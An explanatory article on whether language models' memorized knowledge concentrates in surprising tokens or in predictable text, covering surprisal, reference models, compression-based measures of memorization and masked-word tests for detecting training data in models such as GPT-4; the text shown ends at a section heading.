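# Is memorized knowledge concentrated in surprising tokens or spread across predictable ones?

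## Surprisal, memorization and the claim in dispute

Large language models learn by predicting text, and they can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorization. This raises privacy and copyright problems, and it affects whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Researchers disagree about which parts of a text models memorize. Some think memorization is concentrated in the few words that nobody could have guessed, such as a stranger's name or phone number. Others think it is spread across predictable text, and that models reproduce repetitive, formulaic passages best.

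### Tokens, loss and surprisal

A language model processes text as tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each, while rarer words are split into several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's running example, reduced to a vocabulary of four tokens, the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

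During training, the model makes the same prediction at each position from the true preceding tokens. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As Jurafsky and Martin describe, training averages this loss over all the tokens in a batch, adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average, and repeats.

Surprisal is this same quantity with the logarithm taken to base 2, so it is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. A token the model is certain of has 0. Training code normally uses natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 is about 1.44 bits, but apart from the unit, a model's average loss on a text is the same as its average surprisal. Training on a text therefore pushes down the surprisal of its tokens. The probability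 of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so its total surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

Some tokens contribute much more to that sum than others. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed this around 1950 by having people guess a passage letter by letter. In the game that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the player guessed "the" without a mistake, missed the first three letters of "room", and then guessed the last one. Mistakes cluster at the beginnings of words and where many continuations would make sense.

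Entropy, which is easy to confuse with surprisal, is the average surprisal over a distribution, so it describes the distribution rather than a single token. The four-word distribution above has an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the next word is "all", its surprisal is 1.2 bits, and if it is "that", its surprisal is 3.6 bits. The entropy is 1.75 bits either way, because it depends only on the probabilities before the word is known.

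Papers on memorization often measure the entropy of a different distribution. *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pools the tokens of many training passages, counts how often each token occurs, and computes the entropy of those frequencies. This entropy doesn't depend on word order or on any model's predictions. Suppose a text consists of the numbers from 1 to 1,024 in order, each a single token. Its pooled entropy is exactly 10 bits, yet a competent model would give nearly every number a surprisal close to 0. Low pooled entropy and low surprisal probably go together in most ordinary prose, but a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

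### Surprisal always belongs to a model

A token's surprisal is defined only relative to a model and a context, and it can change a great deal when either changes.

A word that surprises a person may have low surprisal under a large language model. People tend to slow down at words with high surprisal, so psycholinguists use language models to predict reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, found that larger models predict reading times less accurately, with some of the largest errors on names. After "Elvis", for example, a large model gives "Presley" such a high probability that its surprisal is lower than readers' behavior would suggest. Later work reviewed in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found a similar problem with rare words, for which large models learn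 associations that human readers do not have.

Context can also lower surprisal without any change to the model. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) reports surprisals near zero when a passage repeats text from earlier in the model's context, because the model can copy it. These low surprisals don't come from training, which is why Huang and colleagues discard passages whose continuation largely repeats the prompt.

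Models of similar size can also assign very different surprisal to the same text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three models from different families (Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3) on identical data. The sets of passages the three models memorized did not overlap. Passages that one model had memorized had low perplexity under that model (perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token) and high perplexity under the other two. Yet an ordinary file-compression program compressed those passages unusually well. So a text can be easy to compress and still have high surprisal under a good model.

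### One sentence under two models

Here is an invented sentence with a rare name and a date: "The lighthouse keeper, Odalys Brennecke, retired on 14 March 1931." The table gives made-up but plausible surprisals, in bits, under a model that never trained on the sentence and one that trained on it often enough to memorize it.

| Token | Never trained on the sentence | Trained on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
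| The | 3 | 3 |
| lighthouse | 13 | 12 |
| keeper | 2 | 1 |
| , | 4 | 2 |
| Od | 14 | 1 |
| alys | 5 | 0.1 |
| Brenn | 13 | 0.1 |
| ecke | 5 | 0.1 |
| , | 1 | 0.1 |
| retired | 7 | 0.2 |
| on | 3 | 0.1 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.1 |
| March | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 1931 | 7 | 0.1 |
| . | 1 | 0.1 |

We can calculate the date's surprisal by hand. If all options are equally likely, the day (one of 31) has a surprisal of about 5 bits, the month (one of 12) about 3.6 bits, and the year (one of 128) 7 bits.

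"Brenn" has a surprisal of 13 bits (a probability of about 1 in 8,000) under the model without the sentence and 0.1 bits (about 93%) under the model with it. It counts as memorized because of that difference. Someone who reports that memorized tokens are surprising and someone who reports that they are predictable may both be right about "Brenn", if they are using different models' figures. Any statement that memorized text is "predictable" therefore needs to specify the model. This does not settle the whole disagreement, because it leaves open how much memory sits in tokens like "on", which had low surprisal even under the model without the sentence.

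The surprisal of "lighthouse", by contrast, stays at 12 bits even in the model that memorized the sentence, because thousands of texts begin with "The" and that word alone doesn't identify this one. A memorized text becomes predictable only after enough of it has appeared to serve as a cue.

The right-hand column is for the target model, the one being examined for memorization. The left-hand column is for a reference model, which shows how guessable each token is to a model that knows the language but has no memory of this text. The drop from left to right is the token's bits saved. Ideal reference models are hard to find, so researchers use different substitutes. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, use BERT, a small older model with 110 million parameters, on the grounds that small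 models memorize far less. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead use a large model with much wider training data than the target's. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, ask for a model that is competent in the subject but had less exposure to the texts in question. For one of their targets, they use an early snapshot of the same model, saved at step 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run.

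The choice of reference model can distort the result in two ways. A weak reference assigns high surprisal to tokens that any well-trained model could infer, so ordinary competence looks like memorization. A reference trained on the same text assigns low surprisal to everything, which hides memorization. Zhang and colleagues measured the second effect. When the reference had little exposure to the texts, tokens that the target predicted better than the reference did were about 37 times as likely as other tokens to fall in passages the target could reproduce verbatim. The ratio fell to 1.4 as the reference's exposure grew.

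### Memorizing a text and knowing a fact

To test whether a model has memorized a training passage, researchers usually split the passage in two, prompt the model with the first part (the prefix), and compare its output with the rest (the suffix). Borkar and colleagues use 50 tokens for each part and count a passage as memorized only if the model reproduces all 50 suffix tokens when it picks its most probable token at every step. Huang and colleagues use a 100-token prefix and count the edits needed to turn the output into the true 50-token suffix, so near misses also register. Both groups call reproducing the suffix from its true prefix discoverable memorization. It is also called extractable memorization, although some researchers reserve that term for text that an outsider can extract from a model without having the training data. A stricter notion, counterfactual memorization, compares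 the model with one trained without the text.

In the lighthouse example, the prefix could be "The lighthouse keeper" and the suffix everything after it. The target model completes the sentence, while the reference model writes something about a storm.

Knowing a fact is different from any of this. A model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin point out that it could do this without having trained on that exact question, because its training data contain the book itself, many pages about Darwin, and other questions about authorship with their answers. Odalys Brennecke's retirement date, by contrast, appears in only one sentence, so knowing it more or less means having memorized that sentence.

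The distinction causes trouble for anyone who picks tokens with a reference model. "Darwin" has low surprisal under any competent reference, so comparing the target with the reference will not flag it in any particular text. That result is right for testing whether the target memorized the text, but wrong if the aim is a model without knowledge of who Darwin was. The natural reference for that aim is a model trained without the subject. It would lack much more knowledge than a model trained without the sentence, and a far larger share of the tokens would have high surprisal under it.

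### Three forms of the claim

The claim that memory concentrates in surprising tokens is really three claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting another.

In the storage form of the claim, the part of a text that a model had to store in its weights lies at the tokens with high surprisal under a model that lacks the text. "Brennecke" had to be stored, while the "on" before the date needed little or no storage because general knowledge of English already supplied most of it. Morris and colleagues make the underlying distinction between the information a model holds about a specific dataset and the information it holds about the process that produced the data. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea token by token. In their example, the training text gives a phone number for someone called Alice. The target and reference models both assign a high probability to "is" after "phone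 number", so the gap between their predictions appears at the digits instead.

The rival view is that the text models memorize word for word was mostly easy to predict already, and that the memory is spread thinly across many likely tokens. Huang and colleagues found that models come closest to the original text on groups of suffixes with low pooled entropy. Borkar and colleagues found that the passages a model memorizes repeatedly across training runs and model sizes have both low perplexity and a small compressed size. The perplexity result is weaker than it looks, because they measured it with a model that had memorized those passages, and memorizing a passage lowers its perplexity. Compressed size doesn't have this problem.

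Measurements of the gap are consistent with both views. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that the top 10% of token positions held between 30% and 89% of the target's total gain over the reference. The 89% figure fits the storage claim well, but at 30% most of the gain lies in other positions. Between 47% and 94% of all positions showed at least some gain. They also warn that a large gap at a single token does not prove that the token was memorized, since the target may have learned something general there that the reference lacks.

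The detection form of the claim is that surprising tokens are the best places to test whether a model has memorized a text. Ravichander and colleagues argue for it by elimination. A model that correctly fills in a blanked-out word has either inferred it from the context or memorized it. If the word is a minor character's name and nothing nearby gives it away, the model must have memorized it. A correct "on" in the lighthouse sentence would not show memorization. Those who hold the rival view would search compressible, low-entropy passages, because reproduction turns up there, and would test whole suffixes rather than single words. Borkar and colleagues partly take this approach. Before a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, they predict which passages it will memorize, using features that include compressed size and perplexity.

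Under the intervention form of the claim, which is the one with practical stakes, acting on the surprising tokens removes the knowledge with little harm to the rest. Acting on them could mean leaving them out of training, or altering a finished model's internal activity at the positions where it seems to be reciting, as Zhang and colleagues do. On the rival view, such an intervention would fail to remove the knowledge, because a capability such as giving medical advice rests on thousands of ordinary sentences in which no single token is very surprising. A developer who believed this would choose tokens by their subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) choose them that way in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and train a classifier to mark the medical tokens in the training data, whatever their surprisal. They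 then keep the model from learning to predict those tokens, while trying to preserve its knowledge of biology.

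## The argument from compression for surprising tokens

The best theoretical support for the storage form of the claim comes from data compression. A model that has memorized a text can encode it in fewer bits than a model that has not, and researchers can measure the difference. Because this difference is a sum over tokens, it also limits how much memorization each token can account for, and the limit is very low for tokens that were easy to guess.

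### Prediction and compression

Any language model can compress text with a technique called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. For example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" gets the interval from 0 to 0.44, "the" from 0.44 to 0.77, "your" from 0.77 to 0.92, and "that" the remainder. If the next word is "your", the encoder keeps only the interval from 0.77 to 0.92 and divides it for the following token. At the end of the text, the width of the remaining interval equals the product of all the token probabilities. The encoder then sends a binary number inside that interval. An interval of width w takes about −log2(w) bits, so narrower intervals take more bits.

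The code length of a text is therefore its summed surprisal, plus a negligible overhead. A receiver with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly. The lighthouse sentence takes 86.6 bits with the model that never trained on it and 20.1 bits with the model that memorized it. The message is 66.5 bits shorter with the second model, so the receiver's copy of that model must already contain those bits.

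Luck can't plausibly explain savings that large. If a text comes from the distribution that the reference model describes, a model with no information about that text has at most a 1 in 2^k chance of encoding it in at least k fewer bits than the reference does. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million. But no reference model describes natural text perfectly, so some of the apparent savings may come from faults in the reference.

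### Memory of a dataset and knowledge of a language

Morris and colleagues built their measure of memorization on this idea in *How much can language models memorize?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026; an earlier version had a slightly different title). They split a model's knowledge of a text into unintended memorization, which is knowledge of the particular dataset, and intended memorization, or generalization, which is knowledge of the process that produced the dataset, such as English grammar. They estimate unintended memorization by subtracting the text's code length under the target model from its code length under a reference model. If the code is longer under the target model, the estimate is zero.

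For the lighthouse sentence, a code that uses no knowledge of language and treats 50,000 tokens as equally likely needs 15.6 bits per token, or 234 bits for all 15 tokens. The reference model needs 86.6 bits, so general knowledge of English saves about 147 bits. The target's memory of the sentence saves another 66.5 bits.

For natural text, both figures depend on the choice of reference. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on uniformly random tokens. No sequence gives any information about another, so there is nothing to generalize, and the correct reference is a uniform guess. Any saving over that guess must be memory of the specific sequences. As they added training sequences, the total number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they took as the model's capacity.

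Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that each sequence carried exactly 704 bits. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.95 bits per parameter, compared with 3.83 in the original experiments at the same numerical precision. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that the model had not trained on, and found less than 0.25 memorized bits per sequence.

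Other set-ups give other constants. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of small models that learned random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, doubt that capacity grows in proportion to parameters. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, with carefully tuned settings and up to 40,000 passes over the data. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training too soon. However, their parameter count leaves out the table of name vectors, which grew with the number of facts. This disagreement is about how much a model can memorize and has little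 bearing on which tokens that memory helps predict.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on natural text, with datasets of increasing size. The models memorized until they reached capacity. With still larger datasets, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize, likely because a model without room for every text reduces its loss more by storing what many texts share than by storing the details of a single text.

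Large models are far past that point. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at larger sizes, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, so the model can memorize only a tiny part of its training data. Limited capacity alone favors memorizing repeated texts, because storing a text once reduces the loss every time it appears, but it doesn't favor any particular token within a text.

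### From whole texts to single tokens

Morris and colleagues score whole sequences. Their paper doesn't extend the score to single tokens, but the extension follows from the chain rule of probability. A sequence's code length is the sum of its tokens' code lengths, so the difference between two code lengths for the same sequence is the sum of the bits saved at each token.

Surprisal is never negative, so the best a target model can do is to bring a token down to 0 bits. This gives an upper bound:

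bits saved at a token ≤ the token's surprisal under the reference model

If the reference model gives "on" a probability of 0.99, the token has 0.0145 bits of surprisal, so memorizing it can save at most 0.0145 bits. The saving has no lower limit, because the target model can assign the token a lower probability than the reference does, which makes the saving negative and reduces the total.

Suppose the reference model gives 46 tokens of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.99 each and the other four a probability of 1/1,000 each. The 46 predictable tokens have a total surprisal of 46 × 0.0145 = 0.67 bits, and the four surprising ones have 4 × 9.97 = 39.9 bits. A model that recites the suffix perfectly saves 40.5 bits, 98% of which come from the four surprising tokens. The output alone would show 50 correct tokens, although 46 of them needed almost no memorization.

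These numbers are for a form letter with four blanks, and the savings are less concentrated in ordinary prose. In the lighthouse sentence, the four tokens with the largest savings ("Od", "Brenn", "1931" and "retired") account for 39.6 of the 66.5 bits saved, or 60%. The form letter result also depends on the probabilities of the easy tokens. If each of the 46 had a probability of 1/2 instead of 0.99, they would hold 46 bits in total, more than the other four. Long runs of such mildly surprising tokens are common in some kinds of text.

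In real text, loss is distributed unevenly across tokens, and the shape of the distribution varies a good deal. *SuperBPE* (2025) plots the loss of individual tokens over a large corpus. Very common words such as "the", "of" and "to" make up much of the low end, and a tail of tokens has very high loss. Its tokenizer, which can join several words into one token, produces fewer tokens with very low or very high loss. So part of the concentration comes from how a tokenizer splits the text.

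Two other papers measure the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds very low entropy at the great majority of tokens in two collections of mathematical solutions, with only 0.5% of tokens above about 1.6. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) finds a much wider spread for Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary web pages. A fair number of positions there have entropy above 5, which is at least as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely tokens.

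*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compared expected and actual surprisal on books and scientific documents, and actual surprisal was 0% to 4% higher on average. The two entropy studies are therefore a reasonable guide to average surprisal, though they don't show the occasional token to which the model gave almost no probability. The 98% figure is probably realistic for formulaic text and too high for web prose, which fits the wide range that Zhang and colleagues found across models and datasets.

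### Room for memory that goes unused

The bound is the most memory a token could hold, and the actual amount can be much smaller. At "lighthouse", for example, memorizing the sentence saved only 1 bit out of 13.

Tan and colleagues measured the gap between surprisal and storage by fine-tuning a model with half a billion parameters on simple questions about personnel records, with 36 random eight-digit identifiers hidden among the answers. Each identifier had the same surprisal, 26.4 bits under a uniform guess, but how much of it the model stored depended on repetition. After three passes over the data, the model had stored an average of 4.5 bits of the identifiers that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of those that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of those that appeared 16 times.

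The training method mattered too. Tan and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it generated correct answers. The model then stored no part of any identifier, because it never generated one and so never received a reward for it.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an artificial language to show how position in the text matters. The language has 60 tokens, ten in each of six categories. Each string has a core of five tokens, one each from categories A, B, C, D and E in that order, and one token from category U either before or after the core. The rules allow 100,000 different cores, and the models trained on 50,000 of them.

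Because the researchers wrote the grammar, they knew the ideal reference exactly:

| What the model knows | Bits per string | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vocabulary | 35.44 | six choices among 60 tokens |
| The grammar, but no particular strings | 20.93 | six choices among 10 tokens, plus 1 bit for the position of U |
| Exactly which strings were in the training data | 19.93 | one choice among 1,000,000 training strings |

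Wang and colleagues give the first two figures, and the third follows from their design. A model that averages below 20.93 bits on its training strings must have memorized something about them, because even complete knowledge of the grammar can't bring the average below that figure.

As models of three sizes were trained, their code lengths for training strings and for new grammatical strings at first fell together toward 20.93 bits. The smallest model stayed near that level for both. In the larger two, code length later fell below that level for training strings but rose for new ones, and both changes were greatest in the largest model. The larger models were memorizing training strings and modeling the grammar less well.

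The third row of the table shows how uninformative the bound can be. Under the grammar, the five core tokens have 3.3 bits of surprisal each (the first token of a string has an extra bit for the position of U). Yet perfect memory of the training set saves only 1 bit per string on average, and about 0.92 of that bit is at the last core token. Nearly any choice of the first four tokens occurs somewhere in the training data, so memory can't narrow down the options until the fifth. About half of the ten possible endings are then missing from the training data, and a model that remembers which are missing can rule them out. Tokens with equal surprisal can therefore account for very different amounts of memorized information, depending on whether the preceding text is enough to identify the string.

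Wang and colleagues' models generalized from the start of training and memorized later, which they also present as evidence against Morris and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through a single training run.

### The training signal at each token

The way models learn provides another argument that memorized knowledge is concentrated in surprising tokens. At every position, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the correct token's score and lower the others. The error signal is larger when p, the probability the model gave to the correct token, is lower. The correct token's error is 1 − p, and the wrong tokens' errors are their own probabilities, which add up to another 1 − p. The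 total is 2(1 − p), as *GAW-PO* (2026) derives in a study of how to train models on preferred and rejected answers.

| Probability of the correct token | Surprisal (bits) | Total error signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 0.02 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 2.00 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 | 2.00 |

If the target model starts with the reference model's probabilities for the 50-token suffix, the four surprising tokens supply 90% of the error signal at the first training step. Tokens the model already predicts confidently contribute almost nothing, so they change its weights little.

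However, the error signal levels off as surprisal keeps rising. A token with a probability of one in a million has twice the surprisal of a token at one in a thousand, but practically the same error signal. A token with a probability of 1/2 has about a twentieth of the surprisal of the one-in-a-million token, but half of its error signal. The gradient argument is therefore good for separating tokens the model already knows from those it doesn't, but poor for ranking the unknown ones. It also covers only the error at the model's output. The change in the weights depends on how strongly each weight affects the scores, which can differ from token to token.

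A weak signal can also mean that the model has finished learning a token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* when they tried to trace a model's answers back to the documents it learned them from. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and then looked for training documents whose gradients matched the gradient of the question. By then the model was confident about the tokens that stated the fact, so the factor 1 − p reduced their contribution to the comparison almost to zero.

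In one test, the simplest matching method recovered 1% of the correct documents. Removing the factor 1 − p raised this to 35%. Keeping the factor but counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens gave 30%. With both changes, the method found every correct document. This supports the view that what a document teaches is concentrated in a few of its tokens, although the invented facts depended on arbitrary tokens by design, and the researchers caution that the score at a token also reflects the text before it. The test also shows that the relevant measure of what a model learned from a text is its surprisal before learning it, not the finished model's surprisal.

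### Information absorbed during training

Prequential coding is another way to count in bits, and it follows the model through training. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text, both sides train on that batch, the sender encodes the next batch with the updated model, and so on. The total message length is the sum of the batch losses, each measured just before the model trains on that batch.

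*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from this total the length the same data would have under the finished model. On a plot of loss against training time, the difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The paper uses it to estimate how much information the model has absorbed into its weights. For each token, the calculation is the same as for bits saved, except that the reference is the target model's own earlier state.

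The word epiplexity was coined for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Of all the programs that can model the data within a time limit, one gives the shortest combined length of program and encoded data. Epiplexity is formally defined as the length of that program. Whatever that program can't predict counts as randomness.

Surprising data can have almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Under one rule, the pattern was simple and the loss dropped to its minimum almost immediately. Under another, the output was effectively random for the model and the loss never improved. Only a third rule, which mixes order and disorder, produced a long, steady decline in loss. In web text, chess games and images, structure made up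 a tiny fraction of the total information. Text had the most structure, while more than 99% of the information in the images was random.

Most of the surprisal in a corpus, then, never turns into knowledge. High surprisal means there could be something for a model to learn, but often there isn't. The same pattern appears in ordinary training, where *Rho-1* (2024) identifies a category of tokens whose loss stays high throughout.

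This is consistent with the experiments in which models memorized random tokens, because those models saw the same sequences many times. A model learns almost nothing from a random string that appears once, and the string stays surprising. If the string appears many times, the model can store it, but this doesn't help it predict any other string. Finzi and colleagues give configuration files full of random access keys as an example of data with negligible structure, but for privacy, such keys are among the worst things a model could memorize.

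The method has limits as a measure of memory. Finzi and colleagues describe it as heuristic, and its figures are usually several times larger than those from a more rigorous method they also use. They warn that it could mislead when a model overfits, meaning that the model's loss is lower on training texts than on new ones, as it is when a model memorizes its training texts.

The argument for surprising tokens also assumes that the reference model already knows the language, since savings concentrate in names and numbers only in that case. To an untrained model, every token is surprising. With a vocabulary of 50,000, "on" and "lighthouse" both start at about 15.6 bits. By the time the model has learned English, "on" has fallen to 3 bits in the lighthouse sentence and "lighthouse" only to 13, so the predictable word has the larger saving when measured against the untrained model.

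This matters if models memorize some texts before they have learned much else. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the Pythia models, a large fraction of memorization happens very early, before basic generalization appears. A model that memorizes a software license at that stage may have to store its common words along with its rare ones, because it can't yet predict either. A comparison with a later reference model would show almost no savings at the common words, even though the target model once stored them.

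### How the reference model changes the count

Smaller differences between reference models, such as how much text they are given, can also produce large errors. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, average uncertainty fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token when models were given about 100 kilobytes of preceding text instead of 16 tokens. Over a 50-token suffix, that comes to 65 to 75 bits, more than the 40.5 bits of memory in the form-letter example. If the target is given a whole document and the reference only the last few words, the target will appear to have memorized text that it predicted from context.

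The reference model's predictions may also be suited to the wrong kind of text. Before fine-tuning, the half-billion-parameter model that Tan and colleagues used needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence containing only 704 bits of information, because its predictions were suited to ordinary language. With that model as the reference, a target model would save 364 bits on every sequence just by learning that all tokens are equally likely, without memorizing any tokens. Tan and colleagues could correct for this because they had generated the sequences and knew the true probabilities, which are unknown for natural text.

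## Tests that find memorized text through its surprising words

Ravichander and colleagues test for memorized text by asking a model to fill in words it would be unlikely to guess. They designed the test for commercial models such as GPT-4, whose users see only their output and know little about their training data.

### How the test works

The test first uses BERT, the small reference model, to score how hard each word of a passage is to guess from the text on both sides of it. Ordinary surprisal uses only the text before the word.

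Ravichander and colleagues tried two ways of picking surprising words. The first keeps words whose log-probability under BERT is below −12. If the logarithm is natural, that means a surprisal above 17 bits, so BERT gives these words a lower probability than a uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens would (about 15 bits). The second keeps words that BERT ranks below more than 2,000 others. The two methods can select different words. If BERT puts nearly all its probability on one wrong word and ranks the right word second, the right word has high surprisal, but the rank method skips it. The selected words included rare ones such as "loam", and common ones in odd places, as when a character calls someone "basically a hexagon".

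The researchers took at most ten such words per passage. They masked one word at a time, left the rest of the passage intact, and asked the target model to fill in the missing word. Since one correct answer could be luck, they counted a passage as memorized only if the model got at least two words right.

They tested this on BookMIA, a collection of excerpts from popular books, which the models had probably trained on, and from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. They set the thresholds on 1,870 excerpts and tested on 8,000 others, about half from each group. For comparison, they masked characters' names. They also tried prefix completion, in which the model continues an excerpt from its first 50 words and the score depends on how many words of the true continuation appear in the output in the right order.

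| Target model | Test | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prefix completion | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 | Surprising words (by probability) | 81.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | Characters' names | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prefix completion | 53.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Surprising words (by probability) | 75.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Characters' names | 83.1 | 47.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | Prefix completion | 53.2 | 34.7 |
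| Llama-2-70B | Surprising words (by probability) | 64.9 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | Characters' names | 75.8 | 29.6 |

Precision is the share of flagged excerpts that came from the popular books, and recall is the share of popular-book excerpts that the test flagged. Prefix completion's precision was little better than the roughly 50% that flagging every excerpt would give. Picking words by rank gave almost the same results as picking them by probability. Each method found some memorized excerpts that the others missed.

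### What a hit and a miss are worth

These figures imply that GPT-4 passed the test on about 62% of the excerpts from popular books and about 14% of those from new books. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model trained on the excerpt by about 4.5. Precision is 82% when half the excerpts come from the training data, and about 33% when only one in ten does.

GPT-4's hits on new books must be guesses, because it could not have trained on those books. BERT is much worse than GPT-4 at predicting words, and some words that are nearly impossible for BERT to predict are probably not hard for GPT-4. A hit is therefore strong evidence of memorization when nothing in the passage reveals the word, but weaker evidence when the word was hard only for BERT.

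A miss is much weaker evidence than a hit. GPT-3.5 failed the test on 88% of excerpts from popular books and 96% of those from new ones. A miss should therefore lower the estimated chance that a passage was in the training data from 50% to about 48%.

A model can fail the test for several reasons even when it remembers some of a passage. Suppose a word has 17 bits of surprisal and the model has stored 10 of them. The word's probability rises from 1 in 131,072 to 1 in 128, but the model will still answer with something else. Some passages contain no word that passes the threshold, so the test can't detect memorization in them. Model size also matters. In the Llama-2 family, the 70-billion-parameter model recovered about seven times as many surprising words as the 7-billion-parameter model.

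Recall may also be low partly because the models didn't memorize some of the passages counted as misses. BookMIA records which books the models probably trained on, and a model doesn't memorize every page it trains on.

### Newspaper articles and a controlled experiment

The test did worse on news. Ravichander and colleagues used 100 articles that the New York Times had listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI as memorized by GPT-4, and 100 CNN articles from 2023 that the models had not seen. When words were picked by rank, the test had 64.7% precision and 44% recall on GPT-4. The researchers then dropped any word that two other small models could guess, which raised precision to 70% but cut recall to 14%, or 14 of the Times articles. On GPT-3.5, the test with this filter flagged eight articles, and only three were from the Times. Prefix completion did no better than chance on GPT-4, perhaps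 because OpenAI had by then trained or filtered the model to stop reciting articles.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence for the detection claim. The researchers took GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions that appeared after GPT-3.5's training data ended, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on it. They compared how many masked words the model could fill in before and after:

| Words masked | Before (%) | After (%) |
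|---|---|---|
| Words ChatGPT chose as informative | 38.8 | 88.8 |
| Surprising words (by probability) | 17.0 | 89.5 |
| Surprising words that another small model could not guess | 6.6 | 84.8 |

After training, the model could fill in most words of every kind. The surprising words made a better test because the model rarely got them right before training, as one would expect from the bound on bits saved. The comparison uses the same questions and the same starting model, so differences between old and new texts can't explain the result. However, fine-tuning on a small set of questions probably leaves a much stronger trace than most text in a model's original training data does.

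### Newer models

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are now old models, and the closest tests on newer ones ask the model to fill in masked names. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also more than two years old. It counted a passage as memorized if the model supplied one correct name. GPT-4o did so for 61% of passages from scientific papers of 2020, which it had presumably trained on, but also for 50% of passages from papers written after its training data ended. On Wikipedia it scored 80% on both the older texts and the "unseen" ones, but that comparison is weak because the "unseen" texts were later versions of the same articles.

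Better models evidently guess more names from context, so a word that was a good test for GPT-3.5 may be a poor one for its successors. When Janicki and colleagues masked every name in a passage, so that models could not use one name to guess another, all six models did better on the older papers than on the newer ones. GPT-4o got 40% of the names right in the older papers and 32% in the newer ones.

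Fiction still seems to suit the method. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, ran the name test on 12,916 books with GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models. Accuracy was higher for books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers could have used for training, and the effect was larger for less popular books. We would expect this if memory of the full text mattered most for books with little coverage elsewhere on the web. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, calls the reported gain of 21–23% an artifact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The narrow definition matters less here, because a detection test measures how well a model fills in names.

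*Weak Ties, Strong Signals* (2026) extends masking to diffusion language models, which can fill many gaps at once. Masking random sets of tokens often failed to detect training data. Masking tokens that depended little on each other worked better, presumably because each token then adds separate evidence. In the lighthouse sentence, "1931" adds separate evidence to "Od", while "alys" adds almost none.

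### Scoring only the least likely tokens

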